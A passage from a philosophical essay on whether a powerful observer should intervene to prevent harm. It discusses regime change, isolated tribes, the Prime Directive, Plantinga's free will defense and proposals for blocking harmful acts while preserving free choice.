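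We can't judge from single cases whether Mill was right that a gift of freedom does not last. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Downes and Monten (2013) statistically analyzed seventy regime changes imposed by foreign powers in the twentieth century. They criticize earlier studies for ignoring how interveners choose their targets, since those countries may already have better or worse prospects than others, and for concentrating on what interveners did while neglecting conditions in the country itself. They found that sponsoring elections and similar reforms was not enough. Interveners had little success unless the country was economically developed, fairly homogeneous and already experienced in representative government.

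The Harvard Belfer Center policy brief *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and Democracy* reports that weak or poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterward. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) examines two centuries of regime change and finds that it makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, without making conflict between the intervening country and its target less likely.

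I would count these results as partial support for Mill, were it not for West Germany and Japan.

Neither people overthrew its own rulers, yet both have stayed democratic since the Second World War. So a people can keep a freedom that outsiders gave it, although this is unusual. The evidence comes from wars and occupations by human states, so it is weak evidence about an observer that could remove a tyrant without a war, or stop a massacre and leave the government in place.

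### Peoples who avoid contact

Some societies avoid outsiders altogether. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, about 50 indigenous societies in South America live with little or no outside contact. Doctors could cure many of their illnesses, but visitors can kill them by bringing diseases to which they have little immunity.

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (2015), by the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill with Lisa Sattenspiel, measures this danger using records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, and measles, influenza and malaria caused about three-quarters of the deaths. Death rates were highest soon after peaceful contact and fell over time. The true toll is probably higher, because many of the first epidemics went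 unrecorded. Roughly half of the Nahua of Peru died after loggers made contact with them in 1984.

The same year, Walker and Hill, in *Protecting isolated tribes*, nevertheless called on governments to make contact. Brazil and Peru leave isolated peoples alone, but the two anthropologists argued that loggers, miners and others reach them anyway and bring disease, with no doctors to treat it. They recommended controlled contact, with round-the-clock medical care and a supply of food. Walker told VICE News that "people are going extinct while the world watches." He and Hill also claimed that governments that refuse well-planned contact violate their responsibility to protect these peoples.

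Survival International (2015), which campaigns for tribal peoples' rights, called the editorial "dangerous and misleading" and said the contacts it offered as examples had led to many deaths. In *A Dangerous Controversy*, the group added that Brazil had forced contact on isolated peoples for decades, with such terrible results that its Indigenous affairs department, FUNAI, switched in the late 1980s to protecting their land. FUNAI also rejected the proposal, in an open letter that 18 experts signed, as the journalist Jo Griffin reported. Olimpio Guajajara is a leader of the Guajajara Guardians, who patrol forest in Brazil that their people share with uncontacted Awá. He said controlled contact would be another genocide.

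Part of this dispute is about whether a government can in fact keep outsiders away from an isolated village. If it can't, a medical team is better than loggers, but if it can, the team may be the greatest danger the village faces. Walker and Hill's case therefore depends on governments being too weak to guard a forest but competent enough to provide doctors in a remote part of it for years, which is possible but seems optimistic.

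The two sides also disagree about consent. Walker and Hill think isolated people would choose contact if they had full information and knew that nobody would enslave or massacre them. The Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* defends their self-determination instead. Nobody can give them that information without first making contact. Many of them express a view by fleeing or by shooting arrows at visitors, though it may reflect what earlier visitors did to them. An observer that could learn what they would want without going near them would be in a much better position than any anthropologist. Walker has done some modest observation from a distance, using satellite images to count the huts and measure the gardens of 27 isolated communities in Brazil, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above*.

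By the end of 2025, official policy had not moved toward Walker and Hill's position. In March of that year, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its first judgment on peoples in voluntary isolation, which held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. In October, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups worldwide and warned that half could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies acted. Leaving these groups alone protects them only if someone also keeps outsiders away, and governments don't always do that. In September, a Peruvian commission voted against a reserve for isolated peoples that indigenous organizations had been requesting for about two decades.

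### The Prime Directive and the zoo

In the television series *Star Trek*, starship crews follow the Prime Directive, a rule against interfering in the development of less advanced societies. Its defenders in the series give three main reasons. First, nobody can foresee the effects of interfering. In "Patterns of Force" (1968), a historian tries to unite a divided planet by copying the Nazi state without its cruelty, and his deputy turns it against a neighboring people. Second, interfering can undermine a culture's independence. In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), villagers who discover the visitors' technology start to worship the captain, Jean-Luc Picard, and revive a belief in the supernatural that their ancestors had given up. Third, a crew with so much power may abuse it. Picard says in "Pen Pals" (1989) that the rule also protects the crew from letting emotion overwhelm their judgment.

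The episodes are not evidence that interference goes badly, because the writers decide how every intervention turns out. They are more useful for showing when the reasons for non-interference no longer apply. In "Homeward" (1994), a planet is losing its atmosphere, and Picard is prepared to obey the rule and watch its people die. But rescue could hardly have worse effects than extinction, and letting everyone die would not preserve their culture's independence.

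The radio astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that something like the Prime Directive might be real. He proposed that if the galaxy contains many alien civilizations, we have seen no sign of them because they avoid us on purpose and have set aside our part of space as a zoo, or something like a wilderness area. The animals in a perfect zoo would never know they had keepers, so the hypothesis predicts that we will find nothing, which makes it very hard to test.

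The zoo hypothesis requires a lot of agreement among alien civilizations. If thousands of them knew about us, any one could reveal itself, so either they all share the same ethics or some of them enforce it on the rest. Those ethics would have to be rather cold, because the observers would have watched the Black Death and the Rwandan genocide and valued an undisturbed humanity above the lives they could have saved. Even human zookeepers treat sick animals. Fear of being discovered probably doesn't explain the failure to help, since a civilization that can hide from every telescope could presumably make a bacterium less deadly without anyone noticing.

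Humans face a similar choice about wild animals, which starve, fall ill and eat one another in huge numbers. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals form sovereign communities, competent to look after themselves, which humans should not invade or manage. They allow help that leaves this independence intact. The philosopher Oscar Horta objects that most wild animals belong to species that produce great numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after birth. He thinks such communities resemble failed states, and we would not accept sovereignty as a reason to withhold aid from people in a failed state. Horta's objection is convincing in principle, but we understand ecosystems poorly, and some rescues would lead to more suffering. Saving every newborn mouse, for example, would soon cause a famine.

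### Reasons that a wiser observer would still have

Walzer imagined a case in which intervention needs no violence and works perfectly. A revolution in an imaginary Algeria has produced a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that it could put in the water supply to turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it. He says that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, even though no individual chose them from a range of options, and that a foreigner's preference cannot override that.

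Walzer is probably right about the chemical, but it is not a good test of intervention in general because it replaces most of what people believe, which goes much further than the God Machine's interference with murder. Someone could reject the chemical and still want to protect an Algerian woman from a beating, which would not change anyone's religion. Walzer accepts that it may sound paradoxical to give a people the right to a state that violates their rights. It sounds worse if we ask whether the woman herself would claim that right.

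Most of the other reasons for staying out depend on what the intervener doesn't know. An observer that understood Nicaragua as well as the Nicaraguans did would not have to presume that their government fit them, and one that could predict epidemics would know whether it could safely visit an isolated village. Reasons of self-interest would not apply either. Mill thought England should weigh its own safety, but a being that nobody could harm would not need to, and a kind one would not use a rescue as cover for conquest.

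However, an intervener can easily be wrong about its own wisdom and kindness. Mill, for example, sincerely believed that British rule was good for India. A being with any doubt about its own judgment therefore has reason to follow stricter rules than a perfect one would need. Even a being with no such doubt has good reason to explain itself and let people refuse, because they cannot easily tell it apart from a clever conqueror.

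Mill's point about struggle would also carry some weight, because even a perfect giver could not give people the experience of winning their own freedom. Germany and Japan suggest that people can do without that experience, so it is a benefit to weigh against the harm of the struggle, which may include many deaths. A people's wish to govern itself, or to have nothing to do with strangers, would matter too, however wise the strangers were. These are reasons for an advanced being to leave a people's laws, religion and way of life alone, but not to let a government massacre its citizens, or to let smallpox spread when the being could stop it without anyone having to live differently.

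## Could free beings have been made so that they never choose evil?

Unlike a foreign army, a creator could prevent massacres by making people who never want to commit them. Such people would never form the murderous wishes that the God Machine removes as they arise. If they could still be free, God could not justify allowing murder on the grounds that freedom requires it, and neither could anyone else with the power to design minds.

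### Mackie's question

J. L. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that people contradict themselves if they believe both in a perfectly good, all-powerful God and in the existence of evil. His argument goes like this:

1. God is omnipotent.
2. God is wholly good.
3. There are no limits to what an omnipotent being can do.
4. A good being always eliminates evil as far as it can.
5. So a good and omnipotent being eliminates evil completely (from 3 and 4).
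6. So if God exists, there is no evil (from 1, 2 and 5).
7. But there is evil.

Mackie lets believers weaken step 3 to say that an omnipotent being can do only what is logically possible. They can then weaken step 4 and say that God allows an evil when some greater good logically requires it. For example, nobody can show sympathy or courage unless somebody is in pain or danger. Mackie replies that this may explain pain, but it doesn't explain cruelty and cowardice, which presumably matter as much as sympathy and courage. Believers explain those by appealing to free will. They say it is better for people to act freely and sometimes do wrong than to do right like automata.

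Mackie then asks why God did not make people who "always freely choose the good." Since a person can freely choose well once or several times, he thinks it is logically possible for her to do so every time. He concludes that God had a third option, obviously better than making either automata or free people who sometimes do wrong.

Mackie rejects the reply that people aren't free unless they sometimes choose wrongly, because he thinks it turns freedom into randomness. He can't see why a choice that doesn't come from a person's character would have any merit, let alone enough to outweigh cruelty. He also asks why God doesn't leave people free to will rightly and step in only when they begin to will wrongly. The God Machine, proposed about sixty years later, would work in much the same way.

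Mackie makes a good case that a world of free people who never do wrong is possible, but it doesn't follow that God could create it, because what happens in that world depends partly on what the people choose.

### Plantinga's defense

Alvin Plantinga built his free will defense on this gap. He calls a person *significantly free* if she is free to do or not do something and one of those choices would be morally wrong. He means libertarian freedom, so if God causes her to do the right thing, she does not do it freely. Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF!*, quotes his claim that a world whose significantly free people do more good than evil is more valuable, other things being equal, than a world with no free creatures.

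Plantinga also assumes that there are facts about what each possible person would freely do in each situation. Philosophers call this assumption Molinism, after the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina. God knows these facts before he creates anyone, but he can't choose them. He can cause the situation in which a person chooses, but he can bring about her choice only by putting her in a situation where he knows she would make it.

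Suppose that God is thinking of creating a woman called Nora, who could face at most two moral choices. In the morning she finds a wallet and can return it or keep it. In the afternoon her employer asks who broke a machine, and she can admit that she did or blame a colleague. Nora could do right both times, but suppose that she would in fact return the wallet and then blame her colleague. God can let both situations arise and leave her free, but then she blames her colleague. If he makes her confess, she doesn't confess freely. So a world in which Nora freely does right both times is possible, but even an omnipotent God cannot bring it about without her cooperation.

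God could still avoid evil in this case. Once Nora had returned the wallet, he could stop her employer from asking the question or end the world at noon, leaving one free good act and no bad ones. God would be unable to avoid evil only if Nora would go wrong at her first free choice, whichever it was. She would keep the wallet if that choice came first, and blame her colleague if the question came first. Otte (2009), in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds*, points out this odd consequence of Plantinga's view.

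Plantinga calls Nora's condition *transworld depravity*. A person has it if she would do at least one wrong thing whenever God tried to create a world in which she was significantly free and always did right. God could create somebody else instead, but that person might have the same condition. Plantinga claims only that it is possible that everyone God could have created has it. If they all did, God could not have had moral good without moral evil, and he would have a good reason to accept some evil if the good was worth it. Mackie's step 5 would then be false, because a good and omnipotent being might not be able to eliminate evil without losing something better.

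Many philosophers, including the atheist William Rowe, thought Plantinga's defense settled the matter. In *Resurrecting the Logical Problem of Evil*, Hanna (2022) quotes Mackie's 1982 admission that the problem of evil does not show theism's central doctrines to be inconsistent. Hanna, however, thinks a version of the argument from evil based on moral luck still works. Mackie also rejected part of Plantinga's reasoning, finding it incoherent that, before any free creatures existed, there could be facts about them that an omnipotent God had to accept.

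Mackie has a point, since it is hard to see what would make such facts true. But the defense may not need them. If there is no fact about whether Nora would keep the wallet, God can find out what she will do only by creating her. Otte gives a similar version of the defense, in which nothing God could do would guarantee that people made only good choices. This version is also closer to the position of a finite creator, who would probably have to guess what people would choose.

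### Is universal depravity possible?

Otte found a mistake in Plantinga's 1974 definition of transworld depravity. By that definition, a person suffers from transworld depravity only if, for every world where she is free but never goes wrong, she would go wrong if God did everything he does in that world. Otte imagines a world where Adam's only free choice is whether to kill himself. Adam chooses to live, and God then announces that Adam has chosen well and makes him ruler of Eden. If God did all of this, Adam must have chosen to live, so it can't be true that he would have killed himself. Adam therefore cannot suffer from transworld depravity as Plantinga defined it, so it is not possible that everyone does.

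Otte repairs the definition by considering only what has happened up to the moment of choice. He must also exclude true prophecies, because God might foresee that Adam will live and tell the angels beforehand. The definition must also cover people who never exist because of someone else's choice. If Adam kills himself, his son Abel is never born and so never does wrong. The final definition is therefore based on what Abel would do if events had actually led up to his choice.

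According to exapologist (2009), in a philosophy blog post titled *Otte and Plantinga's Recent Exchange*, Plantinga agreed with Otte. Speak (2015) says in *Domination and the Free Will Defense* that almost everyone agrees with Otte, and that with slight repairs transworld depravity works as well as before. Otte also showed that a weaker claim is enough for the defense, namely that *somebody* would go wrong whenever God tried to create a perfect world. If Zac chooses first and chooses badly, the world is not perfect, even if Zeb, who comes after him, would never have done wrong.

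Alexander Pruss raised a different difficulty in *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, arguing that God could always prevent wrongdoing by choosing carefully what to forbid. In his example, Eve can either eat an apple or dance a jig, and God can forbid one of them. If she would dance the jig when God forbade the apple, God can forbid the apple. If she would eat the apple even though God forbade it, then surely she would also eat it if God allowed it and forbade the jig, so God can forbid the jig. Either way, Eve is free and does nothing wrong.

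The argument assumes that someone who would freely do something would still do it if she had all the same reasons for it and fewer against it. Speak thinks a libertarian can reject this. He borrows Plantinga's character Curley Smith, a mayor who accepts a bribe of $35,000, and supposes that Smith was almost evenly torn between conscience and greed. An extra $1,000 would hardly have mattered to him, so if offered $36,000, he might freely have refused out of conscience.

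This is a fair reply, and it is easy to imagine a contrary Eve who would do whatever God forbade. It is much harder to believe that every person God could have created would be so uncooperative, whatever God tried. A defense only has to be possible, not believable, but Daniel Howard-Snyder and John O'Leary-Hawthorne argue in *Transworld Sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense* (1998) that we have no better reason to call universal transworld depravity possible than to call it impossible. Failing to notice a contradiction in a claim does not show that there isn't one. Howard-Snyder has since written that Mackie's argument fails but that Plantinga did not refute it, according to an abstract that exapologist (2013) quotes in *Provocative New Paper on the Logical Problem of Evil by Howard-Snyder*.

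Otte admits that he hasn't proved his own weaker claim possible either, and says only that nobody can rule it out. That is less than Plantinga wanted, but it seems enough to answer Mackie, who claimed to have found a contradiction and so has to show that Otte's claim is impossible.

### What if compatibilism is true?

If compatibilism is true, God doesn't need to hope for Nora's cooperation. Lewis argued that God could settle her choices through her character and still leave her as free as anyone can be. In that case, what she would do depends on how God makes her, so it is no longer a fact he has to accept.

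Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have free will when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict lacks free will because he takes a drug out of a craving that he wishes had no power over him. Nora has free will if she returns the wallet out of honesty and wants honesty to move her. Frankfurt allowed that prior causes might determine both what moves people and what they want to be moved by. On his account, God could have made everyone honest and kind, and they would still be free if they wanted to be that way.

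Compatibilists who worry about manipulation may object to a God who designs people's characters in such detail. But they would have to explain why a character from God is worse than one from genes and parents, which nobody chooses either.

In his lecture *The Free Will Defense*, Robert Koons argues that the defense could survive compatibilism. He points out that, for a compatibilist, a free choice is one caused by the right kind of process, and we know very little about what makes a process the right kind. Perhaps any creature that chooses by such a process would make at least one evil choice. Nobody can rule this out, but it is hard to see why it would be true. If the process can lead Nora to return a wallet, nothing about it seems to require her to steal one another day.

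In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, about 59 percent accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19 percent toward libertarianism and 11 percent toward the view that there is no free will. Plantinga can't dismiss the majority by saying that libertarianism is at least possible, because theories of what freedom is are usually thought to be necessarily true if they are true. He could say that compatibilists are right about the word "free", but that people could also have a power to choose in ways that prior causes don't settle, and that this power is valuable enough to be worth some evil. He would then have to explain what the power adds, since an honest Nora with compatibilist freedom already thinks about what to do, acts for her own reasons and approves of them. Libertarians can say that it makes her honesty her own achievement instead of her maker's. That is worth something,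 but it would have to be worth a great deal to justify the evil that the power allows.

### Free to choose only among good things

Cowan argues that God could have avoided evil even if people have libertarian freedom. The philosopher Peter Geach had suggested that God could make people choose only between good options, perhaps by making them unable to think of bad ones. Cowan doubts that anyone could know what is right without knowing what is wrong, so in his own version people understand evil actions but find them so repugnant that they never want to do them. If Nora were like this, she would never consider keeping the wallet. But she could take it to the owner's house or to the police, or give the owner some money as well, and nothing would determine in advance which she chose.

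Plantinga would say that this Nora is not significantly free and so can't do moral good, since he holds that creatures capable of moral good must also be capable of moral evil. Cowan replies that Plantinga gives no argument for this, and prefers what Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe call *morally relevant freedom*, which requires only that a person be free to choose between options when one is better than another. A woman who gives money to a stranger when she could have just returned his wallet seems to do something morally good, even if she never considered stealing.

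A. A. Howsepian's argument could answer Cowan. He says people do good both by performing good actions and by refraining from evil ones. Nobody can refrain from what she knows she cannot do, so people who can't do evil miss the second kind of good. Cowan objects that most Christians believe Jesus could not sin, and they would not conclude that he was less good than he might have been. This is a strong objection for Christians, but Howsepian's argument is weak even without it. If refraining from evil adds to people's goodness, then we could improve a man by giving him more temptations to resist, such as wallets he could steal, but nobody thinks that would be a kindness to him.

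### A God who cannot do wrong

Most believers hold that God is necessarily good and so could never do wrong. They also think that he is free and lacks nothing of value. If they are right, a being can have every valuable kind of freedom without being able to do wrong, and God could apparently have made people as incapable of evil as he is.

Pruss's *The Essential Divine Perfection Objection to the Free Will Defense* discusses Quentin Smith's version of this objection. Smith distinguishes three kinds of freedom. We are *externally* free to do something if nothing outside us determines whether we do it, and *internally* free if our past physical and mental states, together with the laws of nature, don't determine it either. We are *logically* free if there is a possible world in which we do it and another in which we don't. God leads a wholly good life in every possible world, so he is externally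 and internally free to lead another kind of life, but not logically free to. Smith concludes that logical freedom isn't worth having, and that God should have made people who, like him, lacked it.

Pruss answers with a woman called Patricia, who could not exist without leading a wholly good life. If God creates her, it follows that she leads such a life. Something outside her, namely God's act of creating her, has therefore determined how she lives, and she is not externally free. This problem does not arise for God, because nobody created him. (Pruss also works through cases in which chance, not God, brings Patricia into existence, and argues that her life would still not be up to her.)

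The reply explains well why creatures can't be free in exactly the way God is. It also identifies what Cowan's people would lack: they could choose which good things to do, but God would have settled that they never did anything bad. But it doesn't explain why avoiding this lack would justify allowing even one murder. Patricia's neighbors would be perfectly safe, and she would have no reason to complain about never doing anything she was ashamed of.

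### Heaven

Christians traditionally believe that the blessed in heaven are free and yet never sin. If such people are possible, why did God not create everyone in heaven to begin with?

Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, reply that the blessed cannot sin because of their characters, which they helped to form through earlier choices, when they could have done wrong. Similarly, many decent people could not bring themselves to torture a child for five cents, and this hardly makes them less free, since it reflects the sort of people they have become. The blessed also keep morally relevant freedom, because they can still choose between better and worse good actions. On this view, God could not simply create people in the condition of the blessed, because their goodness would not be their own work.

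This answer is better than Howsepian's because it treats the ability to do wrong as valuable only as a stage towards something else. But many Christians believe that babies who die go to heaven, though they have made no choices. If God gives these babies good characters, he could have given them to everyone. If they have to form their characters after death, people can apparently do this somewhere safer than earth. Most adults also die with many faults, so God would have to complete their characters for them, and it is not clear why he may supply the last part of a good character but not the first.

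Even if people must be able to do wrong to become good, they may not need to be able to do *great* wrong. Nora can learn honesty by having the chance to keep a lost wallet, and she probably wouldn't also need the chance to poison a city.

### How much evil does the defense cover?

If the defense works, it shows that God could exist alongside some moral evil. It addresses what Pereboom, in *Problem of Evil*, calls the abstract logical problem of evil. A person who steals one wallet and never does anything else wrong can suffer from transworld depravity, so the defense could succeed without explaining why anyone commits murder. James Sterba, who quotes Mackie in *God and Purported Logical Arguments from Evil and Suffering* (2024), has revived Mackie's argument with the worst wrongs in mind.

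To account for greater evils, Plantinga adds two possibilities. God may have been unable to create a world with as much moral good as ours but less moral evil, and natural evils such as earthquakes and plagues may be the work of fallen angels, who are also free. Koons considers the objection that fallen angels are extremely unlikely. Plantinga replies that earthquakes can have both natural causes and a supernatural cause behind them. This is true, but it gives no reason to believe in the supernatural cause.

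A being deciding how to make people would want to know how likely they were to do wrong, how badly they would do it, and whether a small change to their desires would help. Plantinga answers none of these questions in his defense. As Koons says, he also does not explain why God made us so vulnerable to what other people do. God might have been unable to stop Nora from freely deciding to hurt her colleague, but still able to block the harm.

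## Could people stay free to choose evil if its harm were blocked?

*The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil* (Cohen, 2025) quotes Plantinga's claim that God cannot give people the freedom to do evil and also prevent them from doing it. But "doing evil" could mean either trying to hurt someone or succeeding, and this freedom may only require God to allow the attempt.

Steven Boër used this difference against the free will defense in *The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence* (1978). *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (Dilley, 1982) calls his proposal "the Boër reform". According to Dilley, Boër grants that free will may be valuable, but suggests that God could let people choose freely and then use "coincidence miracles" to stop the evil they intend. If Nora put poison in her colleague's coffee, for example, the colleague might knock the cup over. Boër thinks this would not intrude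 on the freedom of her will, since she was free to try. She would lose only some freedom of action, as she would if someone took the poison away.

If Boër is right, freedom may explain why people form cruel intentions, but not why anybody suffers from them. David Lewis reports Boër's suggestion that this suffering belongs with the problem of natural evil instead. That would challenge Plantinga's claim that fallen angels might cause earthquakes and plagues because, as Lewis points out, God could have left both Satan and Stalin free to choose while blocking the harm.

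Plantinga's definition of significant freedom requires only a choice between right and wrong, so it doesn't help him here. That choice could be made in thought alone, as in Lewis's example of someone who spends an hour silently composing a speech against God. If wicked thoughts are wrong, God could have given people plenty of significant freedom by leaving their thoughts alone and rigidly controlling their actions. Anyone who thinks God permits injuries for the sake of freedom therefore has to explain why this much freedom would not be enough.

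### If only the choice matters

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a good will is good in itself, and that success or failure makes no difference to its worth. If the same is true of a bad will, a poisoner whose victim spills the coffee is as guilty as one whose victim drinks it. On this reading of Kant, nothing is lost if the harm is blocked, because people can still choose well or badly and God can still judge them by their choices. Human law partly fits this view, since it punishes attempted murder, though usually less than murder.

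A utilitarian, by contrast, judges acts by their effects on happiness, and so would care very little whether people attempted harm if no attempt ever hurt anyone. But no utilitarian would want God to let poison work just to make the choice matter more.

But Kant says that a good will has to use every means in its power, and that a mere wish doesn't count. The same is presumably true of a murderous will, since Nora could wish her colleague dead without having decided to kill him. So even if only the choice matters, people have to be able to try to hurt each other. The main objection to blocking all harm is that they would eventually become unable to try.

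### Would people learn that evil always fails?

In the "Divine Omnipotence" chapter of *The Problem of Pain* (1940), C. S. Lewis imagines a world in which a wooden beam becomes "soft as grass" when used as a weapon, and the air does not carry lies or insults. Wrong actions would be impossible there, he says, so free will would be void. He adds that if God applied this principle consistently, people's brains would be unable to form evil thoughts.

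Neither step is convincing as it stands. If a man swings a beam at his neighbor and God makes it go soft, the man has still decided to hit him, so he has lost freedom of action but not freedom of will. And a God who softens beams to prevent injury doesn't need to block thoughts too, because a thought alone can't injure anyone else.

The story of the knife that turns to jelly has a similar gap. Mawson (2004), in *The possibility of a free-will defence for the problem of natural evil*, treats it as obvious that people would not be free to murder if God did this every time. He does not argue for it, but he says something later that helps. Nobody can intend to harm a person by an act, he writes, without thinking that the act makes harm at least slightly more likely. With that premise, the argument goes like this:

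1. Every attempt to injure someone fails.
2. People notice, and become certain that no attempt will ever succeed.
3. Nobody can intend to injure someone by an act that she is certain will not injure him.
4. So nobody can intend to injure anyone.
5. So nobody can choose between injuring people and refraining.

Step 3 is plausible. Allison could decide to walk her dog only because she didn't know that snow was blocking her door. If snow had blocked it every day of her life, she might have wished for a walk, but she could not have decided to take one.

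Step 2 might take longer than it seems. Mawson discusses Richard Swinburne's argument that the first person to murder with cyanide must have learned from accidents that it kills. Mawson replies that the murderer could have found out by trial and error, or that God could have given people the belief from birth. But in a world where God blocked only deliberate injuries, people would still learn from accidents that cyanide kills and boulders crush. They would lose the intention to kill only if they noticed that boulders did no damage when somebody pushed them on purpose. A farmer in a remote valley might never notice this, but people in a country with hospitals and newspapers would.

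People could still make some bad choices. Mawson points out that they can decide whether to dwell on a fantasy about someone else's suffering, and he thinks they can deserve blame for doing so even though they take no physical action. They could also refuse to help each other. But they could no longer choose whether to injure anyone, a choice Boër had promised to preserve.

Michael Coughlan replied to Boër in *Moral evil without consequences?* (1979). His *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (1987) argues that the case for calling the free will defense irrelevant runs into a dilemma. Blocking harm certainly creates a dilemma about what people know. If they know that attacks always fail, they can't choose to attack, and if they don't know, God has to hide a very large fact from them.

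Blocking only some attacks may avoid this dilemma. C. S. Lewis allows for miracles but wants them to be extremely rare, partly because people need stable natural laws to share a world. He compares miracles to concessions in chess. A player can give up a castle or let his opponent take back a careless move, but there would be no game if the opponent could take back every move. Mawson likewise thinks people could cope with exceptions to the laws of nature if they were rare enough for people's rules of thumb to keep working.

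### How much blocking leaves a choice?

Suppose 1,000 people in some country set out each year to kill. Of these, 990 attack one person each, and ten plan massacres of 50 people each. Half of each group would succeed if nobody interfered, and interference does not discourage anyone from trying. In this invented example, the number of deaths an observer prevents depends heavily on which attempts it blocks.

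| What the observer blocks | Chance that an attack on one person succeeds | Chance that a massacre succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 745 |
| Every attempt | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Nine attempts in ten, at random | 5% | 5% | About 75 |
| Only massacres | 50% | 0% | 495 |

If the observer blocked every attempt, people would soon find out. When half of all attempts would normally succeed, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand, and this country has ten attempts in less than four days.

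If the observer blocked nine in ten attempts at random, about 50 would succeed each year. People might well notice that knives were surprisingly ineffective against human beings. But they would also know that murder sometimes works, and by Mawson's standard this is enough for someone to intend it. Even if the observer blocked 99 attempts in 100, about five would succeed each year, and people already act on much smaller chances when they buy lottery tickets.

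Blocking only massacres would leave people as free to kill one neighbor as they are now. The learning argument would still apply to massacres, because after a year or so of failures people would start to suspect that nobody could carry one out. It is hard to see this as much of a loss. Whether to kill a neighbor is already a very serious moral choice, and few people would feel less free because they could not kill fifty. If the choice to commit a massacre did have some special value, the observer could keep it by blocking nine massacres in ten, with 25 expected deaths from them instead of 250. (James Sterba makes a related proposal, that God should block only the final stage of grave wrongs.)

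The learning argument is therefore a good reason to allow some attacks, but a poor reason to allow them all. Coughlan says that a free will theodicy only has to show that good outweighs evil on the whole. That might show that a world with murderers is worth having, but it would not explain why an observer let 745 people die each year when it could save about 670 of them and still leave people free to choose to kill.

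However, the families of the last 75 people might reasonably ask what justifies partial blocking. The observer could save those people too, but it lets them die so that murder will remain a real option for others.

### Policing and secrecy

People already block some of the harm that others choose to do. Licon (2013), in *Moral Manipulation & the Problem of Evil*, imagines police who know that a man is about to rob a bank and kill bystanders. They have enough evidence of an earlier crime to arrest him first, and Licon thinks they obviously should. Nobody thinks the police have abolished the freedom to rob banks, because robbers know they may get caught and some of them try anyway. If the police went from stopping half of all robberies to stopping nine in ten, it would be odd to say they were destroying free will.

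Licon also proposes a stricter measure, a brain device that would let people intend violence but stop them from acting on the intention. This is closer to Boër's proposal than to policing, and it has the same weakness as Boër's, because people who knew they had the device would soon be like Allison behind a door that never opens.

An observer that works miracles might also inhibit people in a way the police don't, by making its own existence obvious. Mawson explains Swinburne's worry with a driver who is tempted to run a red light. She is less free to do it if a policeman is sitting beside her, and less free still if the Bishop of Oxford and Richard Swinburne are in the car too. If she knew that an all-knowing and just God was watching, she might not be free to do it at all. Mawson replies that libertarians about free will can't accept this last step, because they hold that no belief ever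 settles what a person will choose. He seems to be right, since being watched makes running the light less tempting but doesn't stop the driver from choosing to do it.

Boër's coincidences would avoid this problem at first, because each one would look natural. A gun jams, or a bus pulls up between the attacker and his victim, and the attacker blames his luck. But nobody who counted a thousand such failures would still put them down to luck. To keep complete blocking secret, the observer would have to falsify records or memories, or stage fake successes. Stalin's playpen would need many of these staged successes, since he would presumably expect to hear that people had carried out his orders.

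David Lewis considers the objection that this is deception and replies that God can build a playpen without outright deceiving anyone. He discusses a related scheme in which God withholds free choice itself whenever he knows that someone would misuse it. Lewis says God would at worst be letting people jump to a false conclusion, and could tell them that they were not always free. Telling people would not work if every attack were blocked, because people who knew that attacks always fail could no longer intend one. But an observer that blocked nine attacks in ten could announce it publicly and still leave everybody with a choice, so it would not need the secrecy that also makes hidden help from an AI troubling.

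### Responsibility for other people

Swinburne's second argument would apply even if nobody discovered the blocking. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, he argues that people are deeply responsible for one another only if they can really harm one another. For example, if nothing could hurt a child, his babysitter could tell him good stories or dull ones, but his life would not depend on her, and his parents would have little to thank her for.

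David Lewis thinks that Stalin's choices would have mattered less in a playpen, where their harm was blocked. He suggests a reason that might appeal to Christians, who believe that everything good in the world depends on God's will for its continued existence. Much that was good also depended on Stalin's will, so on this reasoning Stalin had a small share of the power that makes God what he is. Licon offers theists another argument, that if people could do nothing worse than pinch each other, they would deserve very little praise for not pinching.

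This is partly true. Mawson describes a world of "contented solipsists" who can't affect one another and don't want to, and he thinks they would suffer a great evil without realizing it. But an observer that blocked only attacks would leave people able to feed, teach and comfort each other, or to neglect each other. The babysitter would still be responsible for an ordinary child who might choke on a grape, even if nobody could deliberately hurt him. Most people have never been tempted to commit a massacre, and they aren't praised for not committing one.

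A more serious problem is that one person gets the benefit of deep responsibility while another suffers the injury. Lewis imagines God's answer to a prisoner in the Gulag who prays for rescue. God refuses, because if he had been ready to step in, the prisoner's fate would not have been in Stalin's hands and Stalin's freedom would have been less significant. Lewis finds this answer uncomfortable but is undecided about whether it is monstrous. It looks monstrous from the prisoner's side, because he never agreed to suffer so that Stalin could have an important decision to make.

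Swinburne accepts that a perfectly good being may allow an evil only if it has the right to. He thinks God has this right over people because God gave them their lives. But Ana and Vijay also gave their son his life, and that gave them no right to kill him for the price of a boat. God might have more rights than parents do, since he gives people more, but a right to hand a child over to a torturer would have to be very large.

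Swinburne's defenders could reply that the arrangement is fair because we all have power over other people and all run the risk that they will misuse their power over us. Many adults might accept that risk in return for a life in which they mattered to others. But a child who is murdered at four suffers the full harm and has had almost no responsibility for others. And even an adult who accepted the risk would have no reason to prefer a world where half of all murder attempts succeed to one where only one in twenty does.

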